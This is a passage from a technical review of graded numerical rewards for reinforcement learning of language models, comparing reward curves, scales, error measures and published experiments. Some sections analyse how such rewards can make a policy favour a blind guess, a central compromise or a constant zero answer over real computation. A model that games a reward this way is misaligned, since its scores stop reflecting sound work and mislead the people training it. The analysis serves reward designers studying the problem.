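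If a clipped curve reaches zero at the binary verifier's tolerance, every answer the verifier rejects still scores zero. The curve distinguishes only between accepted answers, so a group with no correct answer remains a zero-advantage group. To help with those groups, the designer has to set the cut-off well beyond that tolerance.

Exponential curves never quite reach zero. *RemoteReasoner* (2025), which answers questions about satellite images, uses an exponent of −2 times the relative error of a count, which is equivalent to a scale of 50%. The hyperbolic curve falls much more slowly. For large errors, the score is close to $s/e$, where $s$ is the scale and $e$ is the error, so an answer ten times further off scores about a tenth as much.

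*Thinking in Space* (2024) introduced the ladder to grade estimates of sizes, distances and counts in videos of rooms. The score is the fraction of ten relative tolerances (5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to 50%) that the answer falls within. *Chain of Spatial Thoughts* (2026) uses this score directly as a reward in GRPO. A ladder is easy to explain, but the score doesn't change between one tolerance and the next. Once every answer in a group is within 5% of the true value, they all score 1 and the policy learns nothing more from the prompt.

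Small details of a ladder also change the scores. *Thinking in Space* requires the error to be less than each tolerance, so an answer exactly 10% off passes eight of the ten tests. *RSLiveBench-UAV* also accepts an error equal to the tolerance, so the same answer passes nine. The table follows that convention. Exact ties are common with counts. For example, an answer of 11 is exactly 10% off when the correct count is 10. Floating-point arithmetic can make a tied answer fail a test it should pass, because a computer evaluates $1 - 0.9$ as slightly less than 0.1. *RSLiveBench-UAV* therefore compares counts using only whole numbers. *SpatialEvo* covers the same range from 5% to 50% with eleven evenly spaced tolerances, so an answer that is 10% off scores 9/11, or 0.82.

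### What the scale decides

The scale $s$ determines which errors get noticeably different scores, but its effect depends on the formula. With $s = 10\%$, the score falls to one half at an error of 5% on the linear curve, 6.9% on the exponential and 10% on the hyperbolic. To compare curves fairly, a designer should choose $s$ for each one so that they all reach one half at the same error.

The scale also determines whether the update mostly rewards the best answer or mostly penalises the worst. Suppose four answers are off by 20%, 30%, 50% and 100%. An exponential curve with a scale of 10% gives advantages of +1.62, +0.03, −0.76 and −0.89, so the strongest push is towards the closest answer. With a scale of 100%, the advantages are +1.08, +0.63, −0.16 and −1.55, and the strongest push is away from the furthest answer.

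The best scale therefore changes as the policy improves. Jiao, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Operator*, handle this with a schedule. Their reward for estimates of depth, distance and size is

$$\frac{2}{1 + \exp(k\,d)}, \qquad d = (\hat y - y)^2,$$

where a larger $k$ makes the curve sharper. They set the limits of $k$ at 1 and 100 and raise it along an S-shaped path, so it is about 1.7 at the start of training, 50 halfway through and 99 at the end. If distances are in metres, an estimate that is 20 cm off scores 0.97 at the start, 0.23 at the midpoint and 0.04 at the end. Skinner's trainer raised the line on the wall in much the same way.

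The example also shows that the right scale depends on the units. An error of 10 cm gives $d = 0.01$ in metres and $d = 100$ in centimetres. With $k = 1$, the same estimate scores 0.995 in metres and practically zero in centimetres. Anyone who copies a scale from a paper that uses absolute or squared error therefore has to use the same units.

### What the tail decides

The tail of the curve sets the scores for very bad answers. Suppose a group contains only two answers, 200% and 300% off, and the scale is 10%. Both score zero on the clipped linear curve, so there is no update. On the hyperbolic curve they score 0.048 and 0.032, which gives them advantages of about +1 and −1.

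The exponential curve falls in between, with scores of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ and $10^{-13}$. In exact arithmetic, dividing by the standard deviation would again produce +1 and −1. But software usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is $10^{-6}$, the advantages shrink to about ±0.001, so the constant determines where the policy stops learning.

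A long tail helps a policy whose early answers are all far off, if the closer answers reflect better work. Otherwise it adds noise to the updates, as with the earlier pair of answers 5,000 and 5,100. If early answers are wrong by factors of ten or a hundred, changing the error measure may work better than lengthening the tail. The Fermi score gives 0.67 to an answer that is wrong by a factor of ten, 0.33 for a factor of a hundred, and zero for a factor of a thousand.

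### Why unbounded rewards cause trouble

The simplest graded reward is the negative of the error, which needs no scale. Fang and colleagues included it only for comparison. They warn that when durations vary so widely, this reward gives policy-gradient methods high-variance gradients and can make training collapse. Jiao and colleagues similarly object to squared error, which they expect to produce huge updates early in training and tiny ones later.

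How an outlier distorts training depends on the algorithm. If the size of an update is proportional to the reward, an answer that is 3,000 minutes off moves the policy hundreds of times more than one that is 10 minutes off. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so no advantage in a group of four can exceed 1.73 in size. But the outlier inflates that standard deviation, which shrinks the differences between the other answers' advantages.

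| Error in minutes | Reward $-e$ | Advantage | Reward $1/(1+e/10)$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +0.58 | 0.909 | +1.20 |
| 5 | −5 | +0.58 | 0.667 | +0.48 |
| 12 | −12 | +0.57 | 0.455 | −0.16 |
| 3,000 | −3,000 | −1.73 | 0.003 | −1.52 |

With the unbounded reward, the policy learns to avoid the absurd answer but learns almost nothing about the other three. The bounded reward limits how much one bad answer can count, so the policy can also learn the difference between an error of 1 minute and an error of 12.

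Even when the reward is bounded, a very steep curve can bring the instability back. Fang and colleagues show that the slope of their power-law reward never exceeds $\alpha/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the tolerance, and they use this to bound how far a small change in the answers can move the advantages. The bound is looser when $\alpha$ is larger, $\delta$ is smaller, or the rewards in a group are nearly equal.

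An unbounded reward also has no natural value for an answer that contains no number. In their comparison runs, Fang and colleagues treated such an answer as if its error were $\delta$. With a tolerance $\delta$ of 30 minutes, an unreadable answer would earn −30, while a prediction that was an hour off would earn −60. If the reward instead runs from 1 down to 0, the designer can give unreadable answers 0, and no readable answer can score lower.

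### A smooth score as a random tolerance

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026) derive one of the five curves from the ordinary binary verifier, so its shape is not arbitrary. They train models to write programs that solve the differential equations of physics. Two such programs can both run but differ in accuracy by orders of magnitude, and no single tolerance suits every equation and grid.

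Their solution is to treat the tolerance as uncertain. Suppose the verifier draws a tolerance $\tau$ at random and accepts the answer if $e \le \tau$. Let $F$ be the cumulative distribution function of $\tau$, so that $F(t)$ is the probability of a tolerance of at most $t$. For a continuous distribution, the average verdict is

$$R(e) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\mathbf{1}\{e \le \tau\}\big] = P(\tau \ge e) = 1 - F(e).$$

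The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability that the condition holds. The smooth score of an answer is therefore the probability that a verifier with a random tolerance would accept it.

Cai and colleagues choose an exponential distribution with mean $s$, which has density $\frac{1}{s}e^{-\tau/s}$. Then

$$R(e) = \int_e^{\infty} \frac{1}{s}\, e^{-\tau/s}\, d\tau = e^{-e/s},$$

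which is the exponential curve. They leave other distributions to future work, but the linear curve takes only one more line. If every tolerance between 0 and $s$ is equally likely, the density is $1/s$ on that interval, and for $e \le s$

$$R(e) = \int_e^{s} \frac{1}{s}\, d\tau = 1 - \frac{e}{s}.$$

For larger errors no possible tolerance is wide enough, and the score is zero.

Conversely, any smooth curve that falls from 1 at zero error towards 0 corresponds to a distribution of tolerances whose density is the downward slope of the curve. For the power law, the density is proportional to $\tau^{\alpha-1}$ up to the cut-off, so a large $\alpha$ means that nearly all tolerances lie close to the cut-off. The ladder corresponds to ten equally likely tolerances. The hyperbolic curve corresponds to the density $s/(s+\tau)^2$, which has a median of $s$ but an infinite mean because of its long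 tail. Negative absolute error has no corresponding distribution, because a probability can't be negative.

The designer can use this to check whether a curve suits the purpose of the task. With a scale of 10%, the hyperbolic score at an error of 50% is 0.167, which means that one verifier in six would accept an answer 50% above the true value. Few engineers would agree to that. If half of the people who use the answers need them within 1% and the other half within 10%, the matching reward is a step function that gives 1 for errors up to 1%, 0.5 for errors above 1% and up to 10%, and 0 for larger errors.

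Cai and colleagues use a scale of 0.05 for accuracy, which means an average tolerance of 5%. This is looser than the limit in their evaluations, where a program counts as successful only if its error is at most 1%. In training, a program with a 1% error earns an accuracy score of 0.82, and one with a 5% error still earns 0.37.

Averaging over tolerances also removes noise. If the verifier drew a new tolerance for each answer, two identical answers could receive a 1 and a 0, and the update would strengthen one and weaken the other by chance. The smooth score gives both the same reward. The equivalence holds for the expected reward but not exactly for GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation of smooth scores gives a different update from running GRPO separately at each tolerance and averaging the results.

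Cai and colleagues argue that the derivation makes their reward more than a heuristic. They defend the exponential distribution as the least structured choice because it has the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of all distributions on the non-negative numbers with a given mean. But the designer still has to choose the error measure and the mean, which sets the curve's scale. The derivation gives the curve a meaning once those choices are made, without showing that either is right. The choice of measure also changes the score. With a scale of 1, an exponential curve on relative error gives 0.37 to an answer twice the true value. If the designer instead applies the curve to the absolute value of the natural logarithm of $\hat y / y$, the score for positive values is the smaller of $\hat y$ and $y$ divided by the larger, so the same answer earns 0.5.

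### When a small error hides a bad method

Every curve in the table assumes that a smaller error reflects better work. The multiplication $17 \times 24 = 408$ shows how badly this can fail. The usual method adds two partial products, $17 \times 20 = 340$ and $17 \times 4 = 68$. Some ways of going wrong are:

| How the model got its answer | Answer | Relative error | Exponential score, scale 10% | Fermi score |
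|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guess at a round number | 400 | 2.0% | 0.82 | 0.997 |
| Sound method, slip when adding 340 and 68 | 418 | 2.5% | 0.78 | 0.996 |
| Writes 34 instead of 340 | 102 | 75% | 0.001 | 0.80 |
| Sound method, misplaced decimal point | 4,080 | 900% | about 0 | 0.67 |

The guess gets the highest score, even though it involves no multiplication. The other answers' scores depend mainly on which digit the mistake affected. An answer with a mistake in the tens column loses little credit, while one with a misplaced decimal point receives no credit.

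Choosing a different curve can't fix this, because all of the curves give at least as much credit to the smaller error, and 400 is closer to 408 than 4,080 is by all three error measures. The log ratio narrows the gap between the two errors, but it also gives the guess of 400 almost full credit. Suppose a policy that works through the multiplication gets 408 some of the time and 4,080 otherwise. To outscore a policy that always answers 400, it has to be right more than 82% of the time under the exponential score and more than 99% of the time under the Fermi score. With a binary reward, being right even occasionally is enough.

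A tighter cut-off removes the credit for guessing. If a linear curve reaches zero at 1% error, the answer 400 earns nothing, but neither does 418, and the reward is nearly as sparse as the binary one. A verifier could also give some credit for particular slips, such as being wrong by exactly a factor of ten. That rewards the sound method behind 4,080, but the designer must know in advance which slips are common and accept that a careless answer may sometimes match one.

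The assumption is much safer when the task is a kind of measurement. To read a bar's height off a chart, the model has to find the right bar and the right axis and then estimate a position between two marks. If the reading is 3% off, usually only the estimate was poor. Zhang and colleagues set their 2% limit after finding that people's own readings consistently fell within it. The programs in Cai and colleagues' work are similar, because a more accurate numerical method generally produces a solution closer to the reference.

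Their error measure also gives almost no credit to a program that returns zero everywhere. It divides the size of the error across the whole solution by the size of the true solution, so that program's error is 100%. With a scale of 5%, its accuracy score is about two billionths. Before training on any task, a designer can make the same check by scoring the best answer that requires no work and comparing it with the score for sound work that contains typical mistakes.

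## Which guess a smooth score favours when the model is unsure

The guess of 400 for $17 \times 24$ scores well because it is close to the true value. When the policy can't compute the true value, it has to pick a guess that scores well on average over several possible values. The reward determines which guess that is, and that guess may not be the value most likely to be right.

Suppose a thousand training prompts look alike to the policy. The true value is 60 on 400 of them, 100 on 200 and 140 on the other 400. Each prompt has one fixed answer, but the policy can't tell the prompts apart, so it faces a truth of 60, 100 or 140 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The average rewards are:

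| Answer | Binary | $1 - \lvert\text{error}\rvert/200$ | $\max(0,\,1-\text{relative error})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 140 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

Under absolute-error scoring (middle column), an answer of 100 gets 1 on a fifth of the prompts and 0.8 on the rest, for an average of 0.84. Absolute-error scoring therefore favours the value least likely to be right. Relative-error scoring favours 60 and gives 140 a much lower score, although the two are equally likely to be right.

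Varying the guess doesn't raise the average score. A policy that answers 60, 100 and 140 in proportion to their probabilities earns 0.81 under the absolute-error score, less than a policy that always answers 100. All three rewards push the policy towards repeating a single guess.

### The best guess for each error measure

Forecasters have studied this problem for decades because they too must often reduce an uncertain quantity to one number. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) collects the main results.

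For absolute error, the best guess is the median. Raising a guess by one unit reduces the error by one whenever the truth is higher and increases it by one whenever the truth is lower. Raising the guess therefore lowers the expected error until half the probability lies on each side.

For squared error, the best guess $x$ is the mean of the true value $Y$. The derivative of the expected squared error $\mathbb{E}[(x-Y)^2]$ with respect to $x$ is $2(x - \mathbb{E}[Y])$, which is zero only when $x = \mathbb{E}[Y]$.

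Relative error divides each absolute error by the true value, so small true values count for more. *Using the Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (2015) treats this division as a fixed weight on each case, so the best guess is a weighted median. In the example, dividing each probability by its value gives weights of 0.4/60, 0.2/100 and 0.4/140, or 58%, 17% and 25% of the total. More than half the weight is on 60, so 60 is the weighted median. For positive quantities, the weighted median is never above the ordinary median, and *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) notes that it is sometimes much lower.

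If the code divides by the answer instead of the true value, the bias reverses. The weights become $0.4 \times 60$, $0.2 \times 100$ and $0.4 \times 140$, which puts 56% on 140. (Gneiting's own terms invite this mistake. He calls the usual measure "absolute percentage error" and keeps "relative error" for the version that divides by the forecast.)

The mean and the median coincide in the example because the values are symmetric. Replacing 140 with 300 separates them:

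| Error measure | Best guess | Truth 60, 100 or 140 | Truth 60, 100 or 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, narrow tolerance | likeliest value | 60 or 140 | 60 or 300 |
| Absolute error | median | 100 | 100 |
| Squared error | mean | 100 | 164 |
| Relative error | median, weighted towards small values | 60 | 60 |
| Error divided by the answer | median, weighted towards large values | 140 | 300 |
| Log ratio | median | 100 | 100 |

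The log ratio has no low bias because taking logarithms preserves the order of the values, and so preserves the median.

A binary reward with a wide tolerance can also favour a compromise. Gneiting shows that the best guess is the midpoint of the interval most likely to contain the true value, among intervals twice as wide as the tolerance. If the tolerance in the original example is 20, an answer of 80 passes when the truth is 60 or 100. This answer is never exactly right, but it earns 0.6 on average, more than any of the three possible values.

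### The zero answer

An answer of 0 has a relative error $e$ of exactly 1 for any nonzero true value. A model that answers 0 regardless of the question therefore gets a reward of 0.37 under $\exp(-e)$ and 0.5 under $1/(1+e)$.

In the 60/100/140 example, answering 0 is a poor choice because answering 60 earns 0.76 under $\exp(-e)$. Answering 0 becomes attractive when the policy can't get within a factor of two. Suppose honest attempts miss by a factor of ten, half too high and half too low. The low ones earn 0.41 and the high ones almost nothing, for an average of 0.20, compared with 0.37 for answering 0. If some attempts are exactly right and the rest miss like this, more than 21% must be right for honest attempts to beat answering 0. Under $1/(1+e)$, the threshold is 27%.

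Gneiting demonstrates the extreme case by simulating an asset whose daily value is often close to zero. One forecaster knows how the simulation works and predicts the true expected value each day. Another always predicts 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the first forecaster's average relative error is about 258,000, and the second's is about 14,000. Always predicting $10^{-10}$ lowers the average to 1.00. Under squared error, the first forecaster does much better than the second. Gneiting concludes that this percentage measure tends to support "severe underforecasts", and he urges the many businesses that use it to reconsider.

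A similar problem arises with quantities that can be positive or negative. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* (2016) shows fitted predictions settling at or near 0, because a prediction of 0 has an error of 100%, while a guess with the wrong sign has a larger error.

### When the choice matters

If the policy can calculate the answer exactly, only one value is possible, so the mean, median and most likely value are the same, and every curve gives that value the highest score. The differences between the three matter when the policy has to estimate the answer, or when it could calculate it but doesn't yet do so reliably.

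In that intermediate case, a generous score reduces the incentive to calculate, as it did with $17 \times 24$. If a failed calculation earns 0, calculating beats the best guess in the example when it succeeds more than 40% of the time under the binary reward, or more than 84% of the time under the absolute-error score.

The usual reply is that the user may want a central estimate. *Consistent Scores*, a notebook of worked forecasting examples, defines hedging as issuing a forecast that differs from one's true belief in order to improve the score. By that definition, a forecaster who is asked for the mean rainfall, as in one of the notebook's examples, isn't hedging by giving a middling figure. Squared error is a suitable score for this task because it rewards reporting the mean.

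For the transit delays in Fang and colleagues' work, the best summary to report depends on how it will be used. A planner who adds up the cost of many delays needs the mean, while a passenger may care more about the typical delay, which is closer to the median. Gneiting advises telling forecasters in advance either how their answers will be scored or which summary to report. A designer can follow this advice by asking for the median in the prompt and scoring absolute error.

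A middle guess is much harder to defend when a physics problem has one derivable answer. If one derivation gives 60 and another gives 140, answering 100 hides the model's uncertainty about which derivation is right.

### What GRPO's division changes

The best guesses above maximise the average reward. GRPO optimises a slightly different objective, because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which depends on the true value.

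In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to state the probability that switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. Their score was highest on average when the model gave its honest probability. With GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of the scores, the model became so overconfident that its stated probabilities differed from observed frequencies by 0.29 on average. Without the division, the gap was 0.04.

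*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. In large groups, the division effectively replaces each outcome's probability $p_k$ with a value roughly proportional to $p_k/\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the scores when outcome $k$ is the truth. The resulting forecasts can be too confident, too cautious or shifted towards particular outcomes.

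Dividing by the group's standard deviation can remove relative error's bias towards low guesses. All the answers in a group have the same true value, so their relative errors are their absolute errors divided by one constant. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels that constant. Without clipping, $1-\text{relative error}$ therefore gives exactly the same advantages as $1-|\text{error}|/200$.

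Clipping the reward at zero makes the cancellation inexact, but the preferred guess still changes in the example. If the policy guesses 60, 100 and 140 equally often and the groups are large, the average advantages under $\max(0,\,1-\text{relative error})$ are −0.10, +0.18 and −0.08. The update therefore strengthens 100, even though 60 has the highest average reward. PPO and versions of GRPO that only subtract the mean don't have this correction, so a designer who switches algorithms may introduce a bias toward low guesses without changing the reward.

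Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't reliably prevent training from favouring an answer of 0. In a group with one attempt ten times too high, one ten times too low and one answer of 0, the 0 gets an advantage of +0.60 under $\exp(-e)$.

### Evidence from language models

We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures whether language models shift towards central or low guesses under these rewards. The closest evidence is about how widely a model's guesses vary.

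Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, trained Qwen3-4B to predict properties of computer programs and molecules. They sampled many guesses per question and built intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time. After training on squared error, the actual share differed from 90% by an average of 42 percentage points, even after a correction to the spread. The gap was 15 points after ordinary fine-tuning on the correct numbers and 3 points with a reward that also accounted for the spread of the guesses.

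On program running times, squared-error training also produced fewer sets of guesses that included values both above and below the true time. This fits the prediction that scoring answers individually favours repeating one guess, but it doesn't show that the guess was the mean. The model also didn't give the same central number for every question, since its predictions ranked the programs about as well as the fine-tuned model's, with rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.61.

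*Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to showing central guesses. It lists three typical outputs from a forecasting model: a flat line at the average, a copy of the recent past, and a real forecast. Their squared errors can be close enough to weaken the training signal. The example shows that a central guess can score about as well as a real forecast, but not that training makes such guesses more common.

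*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports on a search agent that gives text answers. Its partial-credit score stayed at 0.50 while its share of exact matches fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. This is only loosely parallel to the case of numeric answers, because text has no mean or median.

### Choosing the scale and the tail

A curve's scale determines whether it behaves more like a binary reward or like the error measure underneath it. In the example, the possible values are 40 apart. If a curve on absolute error has a scale $s$ much smaller than that, a near miss earns almost nothing and the best guess is 60 or 140. With a large scale, the best guess is 100. The switch happens at a different point for each curve:

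| Curve on absolute error | 100 becomes the best guess when $s$ exceeds | Error that scores one half at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, clipped at zero | 60 | 30 |
| Exponential | 57.7 | 40 |
| Hyperbolic | 80 | 80 |

The hyperbolic curve has the longest tail, yet it is the slowest to favour the compromise guess. It falls steeply near zero error, so an exact answer scores much higher than a near miss. If all three curves give one half at an error of 50, the linear and exponential curves favour the compromise, 100, while the hyperbolic curve still favours 60 or 140.

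A curve with a flat top has the opposite effect, because small misses lose almost no credit. Suppose 60 and 140 are equally likely and 100 is impossible. Under the power law $1-(e/100)^2$, where $e$ is now the absolute error, answering 100 scores 0.84 on average, while answering 60 or 140 scores 0.68. Jiao and colleagues' curve is also flat at the top, but their schedule sharpens it during training, so the best guess can shift from a compromise to the most likely value.

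The scale matters only relative to the policy's uncertainty. *Evaluating the Expressive Appropriateness of Speech in Rich Contexts* (2026) trains a model to rate speech with an exponential reward whose scale is one point, plus a similar term that compares ratings after rounding them down. If ratings of 2, 3 and 4 have probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, this reward averages 1.06 for answering 2 or 4 and 0.99 for answering 3, so a one-point scale is too narrow to favour the middle rating here.

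At the other extreme, *Vision-Language Reasoning for Geolocalization* (2026) uses a reward for locating a photograph that falls smoothly with distance, which is capped at 20,000 km, about half the Earth's circumference. Suppose a photograph could be from Lisbon, Cape Verde or north-eastern Brazil, with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If the reward fell roughly in a straight line with distance, Cape Verde would be the best guess because it lies between the other two.

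For exact answers, the scale should therefore be small compared with the gaps between plausible answers. The designer should widen it only while correct answers are too rare to learn from. For estimates, the designer should first decide whether users need the mean, the median or the most likely value, then choose an error measure that rewards that value and a scale wide enough that the score still favours it.

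With relative error, a narrow scale also reduces the bias towards low guesses and the reward for answering 0. At a scale of 10%, the exponential curve gives 0.405 for answering 60 in the example, 0.404 for 140 and about 0.00005 for 0. The hyperbolic curve still gives 0.09 for 0. If the policy is too inaccurate to get any signal from a narrow scale, the log ratio is a better choice for positive quantities, because it can have a wide scale without favouring low guesses, and the designer can give no reward for an answer of 0.

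## What experiments with continuous numerical rewards have found

Few experiments have compared an error-based reward with a simpler one on the same language model. Two of them, by Fang and colleagues on transit delays and by Cai and colleagues on programs that solve the equations of physics, use formulas given earlier. A third, *CADENCE* (Jha and Kumar, 2026), trained a small model on school mathematics, partly by having it imitate a larger one, and gave wrong answers some credit for being numerically close. Zhang and colleagues also used a graded reward to train models to read charts, but did not compare it with any other reward.

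In the table, $e$ is the error in the measure that each study chose.

| Study | Starting models | Graded reward | Alternative tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Four models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | $1-(e/\delta)^{\alpha}$, zero beyond $\delta$ minutes | Binary reward; negative error |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 and 7 billion | $(1-e/0.02)^2$, zero beyond 2% | None |
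| Cai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3, 7 and 14 billion | $\exp(-e/0.05)$ times a physics factor | Reward of 1 for any program that runs |
| Jha and Kumar | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | $0.1/(1+e)$ for wrong answers | Same method without this credit |

Only the transit study swaps a graded reward for a plain binary one and changes nothing else.

### Three rewards for the same delays

The transit models read a service alert, such as a notice of a signal problem, and predict how many minutes the disruption will last. Fang and colleagues trained each model for 100 steps, sampling eight answers per alert. Their main comparison of rewards used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the DAPO algorithm. The graded reward fell linearly from 1 at zero error to 0 at an error of 30 minutes, and the binary reward was 1 for any error under 30 minutes.

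| Reward | Within 5 minutes | Within 10 | Within 30 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 43.1% | 63.7% | 80.7% | 38.5 min |
| Negative error | 41.9% | 61.1% | 79.9% | 39.4 min |
| Binary | 38.5% | 54.8% | 77.2% | 40.6 min |

(The lower two rows apply the percentage changes in the paper to the figures in the first row.)

Fang and colleagues use five-minute accuracy as their main measure and call the binary reward's drop catastrophic. That measure is unfair to a binary reward with a 30-minute tolerance, which gives the same reward for a one-minute miss as for a 29-minute miss. They report no binary run with a five-minute tolerance. The share of predictions within 30 minutes is a fairer measure because it matches the binary reward's tolerance. The binary reward trailed on that measure too, by 3.5 percentage points.

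The negative error rewards a low average error directly, but training with it produced a slightly higher average error than training with the graded reward. The researchers had preferred bounded rewards because of the risk that training would collapse, but it didn't collapse with the negative error.

It is hard to say how much of this is noise, since the paper gives one figure per setting and no spread across seeds, but duplicate entries in its table allow a rough estimate. The table lists the switch from DAPO to GRPO twice, with the same description of everything else, once as a 2.4% relative loss in five-minute accuracy and once as a 0.2% gain. It also lists a change of base model twice, as a loss of 4.9% and of 0.9%. Whether these entries are repeat runs or mistakes, a difference of 2 to 4% means little. The negative error's deficit of 2.9% falls within that range, but the binary reward's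 deficit was well above it, at 10.6%, and at 13.2% with GRPO.

The binary reward may be weak on its own target because it rewards lucky predictions. A prediction that misses by 28 minutes passes, but the same reasoning on a similar alert could easily miss by 32 and fail. A miss of two minutes is better evidence of sound reasoning, but only the graded reward gives it more credit.

### Width and steepness

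Fang and colleagues also varied the tolerance $\delta$ and the exponent $\alpha$ with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The third column below, calculated from the formula, shows how much reward an answer loses for being five minutes off.

| $\delta$ | $\alpha$ | Cost of a 5-minute miss | Within 5 minutes | Within 10 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 0.5 | 0.71 | 43.6% | 62.0% | 36.2 min |
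| 10 min | 1 | 0.50 | 45.4% | 63.1% | 38.3 min |
| 60 min | 0.5 | 0.29 | 43.4% | 61.4% | 36.2 min |
| 10 min | 2 | 0.25 | 47.1% | 60.1% | 39.9 min |
| 30 min | 1 | 0.17 | 41.6% | 63.1% | 38.2 min |
| 30 min | 2 | 0.03 | 41.8% | 62.2% | 38.7 min |

They conclude that a smaller tolerance and a larger exponent help when the goal is tight accuracy. The 60-minute run doesn't fit that rule, since it beat both 30-minute runs. The amount of reward lost for a five-minute error separates the runs better. Where it was below 0.2, five-minute accuracy stayed under 42%, and in the other four runs accuracy was above 43%. Under the binary reward, such an error loses no reward, and the Qwen model reached only 38.5%. Six single runs can't establish a pattern that nobody predicted in advance, but it is quick to check how far a reward curve falls over the errors that matter.

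All of these models did poorly on long disruptions. The language model with the best five-minute accuracy came within five minutes 47.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the best conventional regression model, but its average error was higher, at 39.9 minutes compared with 30.9. A bounded reward encourages this mix of more close predictions and a higher average error, because it gives zero for a miss of 200 minutes and for one of 2,000.

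The prompt also affected average error more than the reward did. When the researchers gave the Qwen model a table of typical durations for each kind of incident, its average error fell by 11%, to about 34 minutes, but its five-minute accuracy also fell, by 8.9%. Changing the reward had moved that model's average error by about 5% at most.

### What credit inside the tolerance can add

The transit and chart rewards both reach zero at the edge of a tolerance, so they grade only the answers inside it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation limits what that grading can do. Suppose one answer in a group of $G$ falls inside the tolerance and earns $r$, while the others earn 0. The mean is $r/G$ and the standard deviation is $r\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the accepted answer's advantage is

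$$\frac{r - r/G}{r\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1}.$$

The reward $r$ cancels, so the one accepted answer in a group of eight gets +2.65 whether it is exact or barely inside the tolerance, just as it would under a binary reward.

The grading therefore changes the update only when at least two answers in a group pass. If the policy passes 1% of the time, that happens in 0.3% of groups of eight. At 10% it happens in 19% of groups, and at 50% in 96%.

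A 2% band therefore adds almost nothing for a model that starts far off. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by first training the model to imitate 68,500 worked examples, then limiting reinforcement learning to 3,400 questions that it got right in some attempts and wrong in others.

When several answers pass, the steep reward curve can penalise some of them. In a group of eight, for example, one reading might be 0.2% off, another 1.8% off, and the rest outside the band. The rewards are then 0.81, 0.01 and six zeros, which give advantages of +2.65 for the first reading, −0.35 for the second and −0.38 for the failures. The update makes the second reading less likely, even though it counts as correct on the benchmark. A binary reward would have given both readings +1.73. This penalty may usefully push the model to be more precise, or it may discourage a sound method that happened to produce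 a slightly worse estimate.

The chart experiments can't settle which, because they include no binary version. They compare stages of training instead, on questions about charts with no printed values:

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Imitation only | 50.2% | 61.9% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 56.6% | 64.8% |
| Both | 60.1% | 66.0% |

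Reinforcement learning helped with or without imitation, but the gain is smaller when the trained models are compared with untrained models that answered directly, with no written reasoning. Answering this way, the smaller untrained model scored 57.7% and the larger one 66.3%. After training, they reached 61.3% and 67.1% in the paper's main results. Much of the larger model's improvement therefore came from recovering what it had lost by reasoning in writing. All the figures come from one pass with a single random seed.

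The test questions may also overlap with the training questions. According to the appendix, the researchers picked the reinforcement-learning questions by running the model over the entire benchmark dataset. The benchmark can't be the only source, because it has 2,453 questions and training used 3,400, but the description doesn't make clear how much the two sets overlap.

### Accurate solvers or merely working ones

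Cai and colleagues had models write programs for eight families of equations, including the flow of fluids and the spread of heat with chemical reactions. A program received a reward of 0 if it crashed or returned an array with the wrong shape or non-finite values. For other programs, the reward was the product of two factors, the first of which was the exponential accuracy score, with its scale of 5%.

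The second factor checks physical consistency. Substituting a computed solution into the original equation leaves a residual, the amount by which the two sides fail to balance. Even a good numerical solution has one, because it lives on a grid. The verifier therefore compares the size of the program's residual, $\rho$, with that of the reference solution, $\rho^\star$, and awards

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|\rho-\rho^\star|}{2\rho^\star}\right),$$

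apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. A residual twice the reference's still earns 0.61, and so does a residual of zero. A program gains nothing by satisfying the equation on the grid more exactly than the reference does.

To test the accuracy factor, Cai and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model once with a reward of 1 for any valid program and once with that reward multiplied by the accuracy score. Neither reward included the physics factor. A program passed the evaluation if its error was at most 1%.

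| Measure | Valid program only | With accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained equations: single programs that passed | 58% | 71% |
| Trained equations: at least one pass in eight | 76% | 84% |
| Trained equations: median error of the best in eight | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| New equations: single programs that passed | 3% | 10% |
| New equations: at least one pass in eight | 21% | 33% |

The accuracy score did better on every measure, but the samples are small. The first row covers 64 programs, eight for each of eight equations, so the gap there is about eight programs. On the ten new equations, 3% and 10% are roughly two and eight programs out of 80.

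In this comparison, rewarding accuracy worked better than ignoring it. Because the simpler reward didn't measure accuracy at all, the comparison doesn't show whether a smooth accuracy score is better than a binary one. A reward of 1 for any error below 1% might have produced some or all of the gain. On the new equations, rewarding validity alone seems to have done some harm, since after imitation training and before any reinforcement learning, the model passed at least once in eight attempts on 28% of cases.

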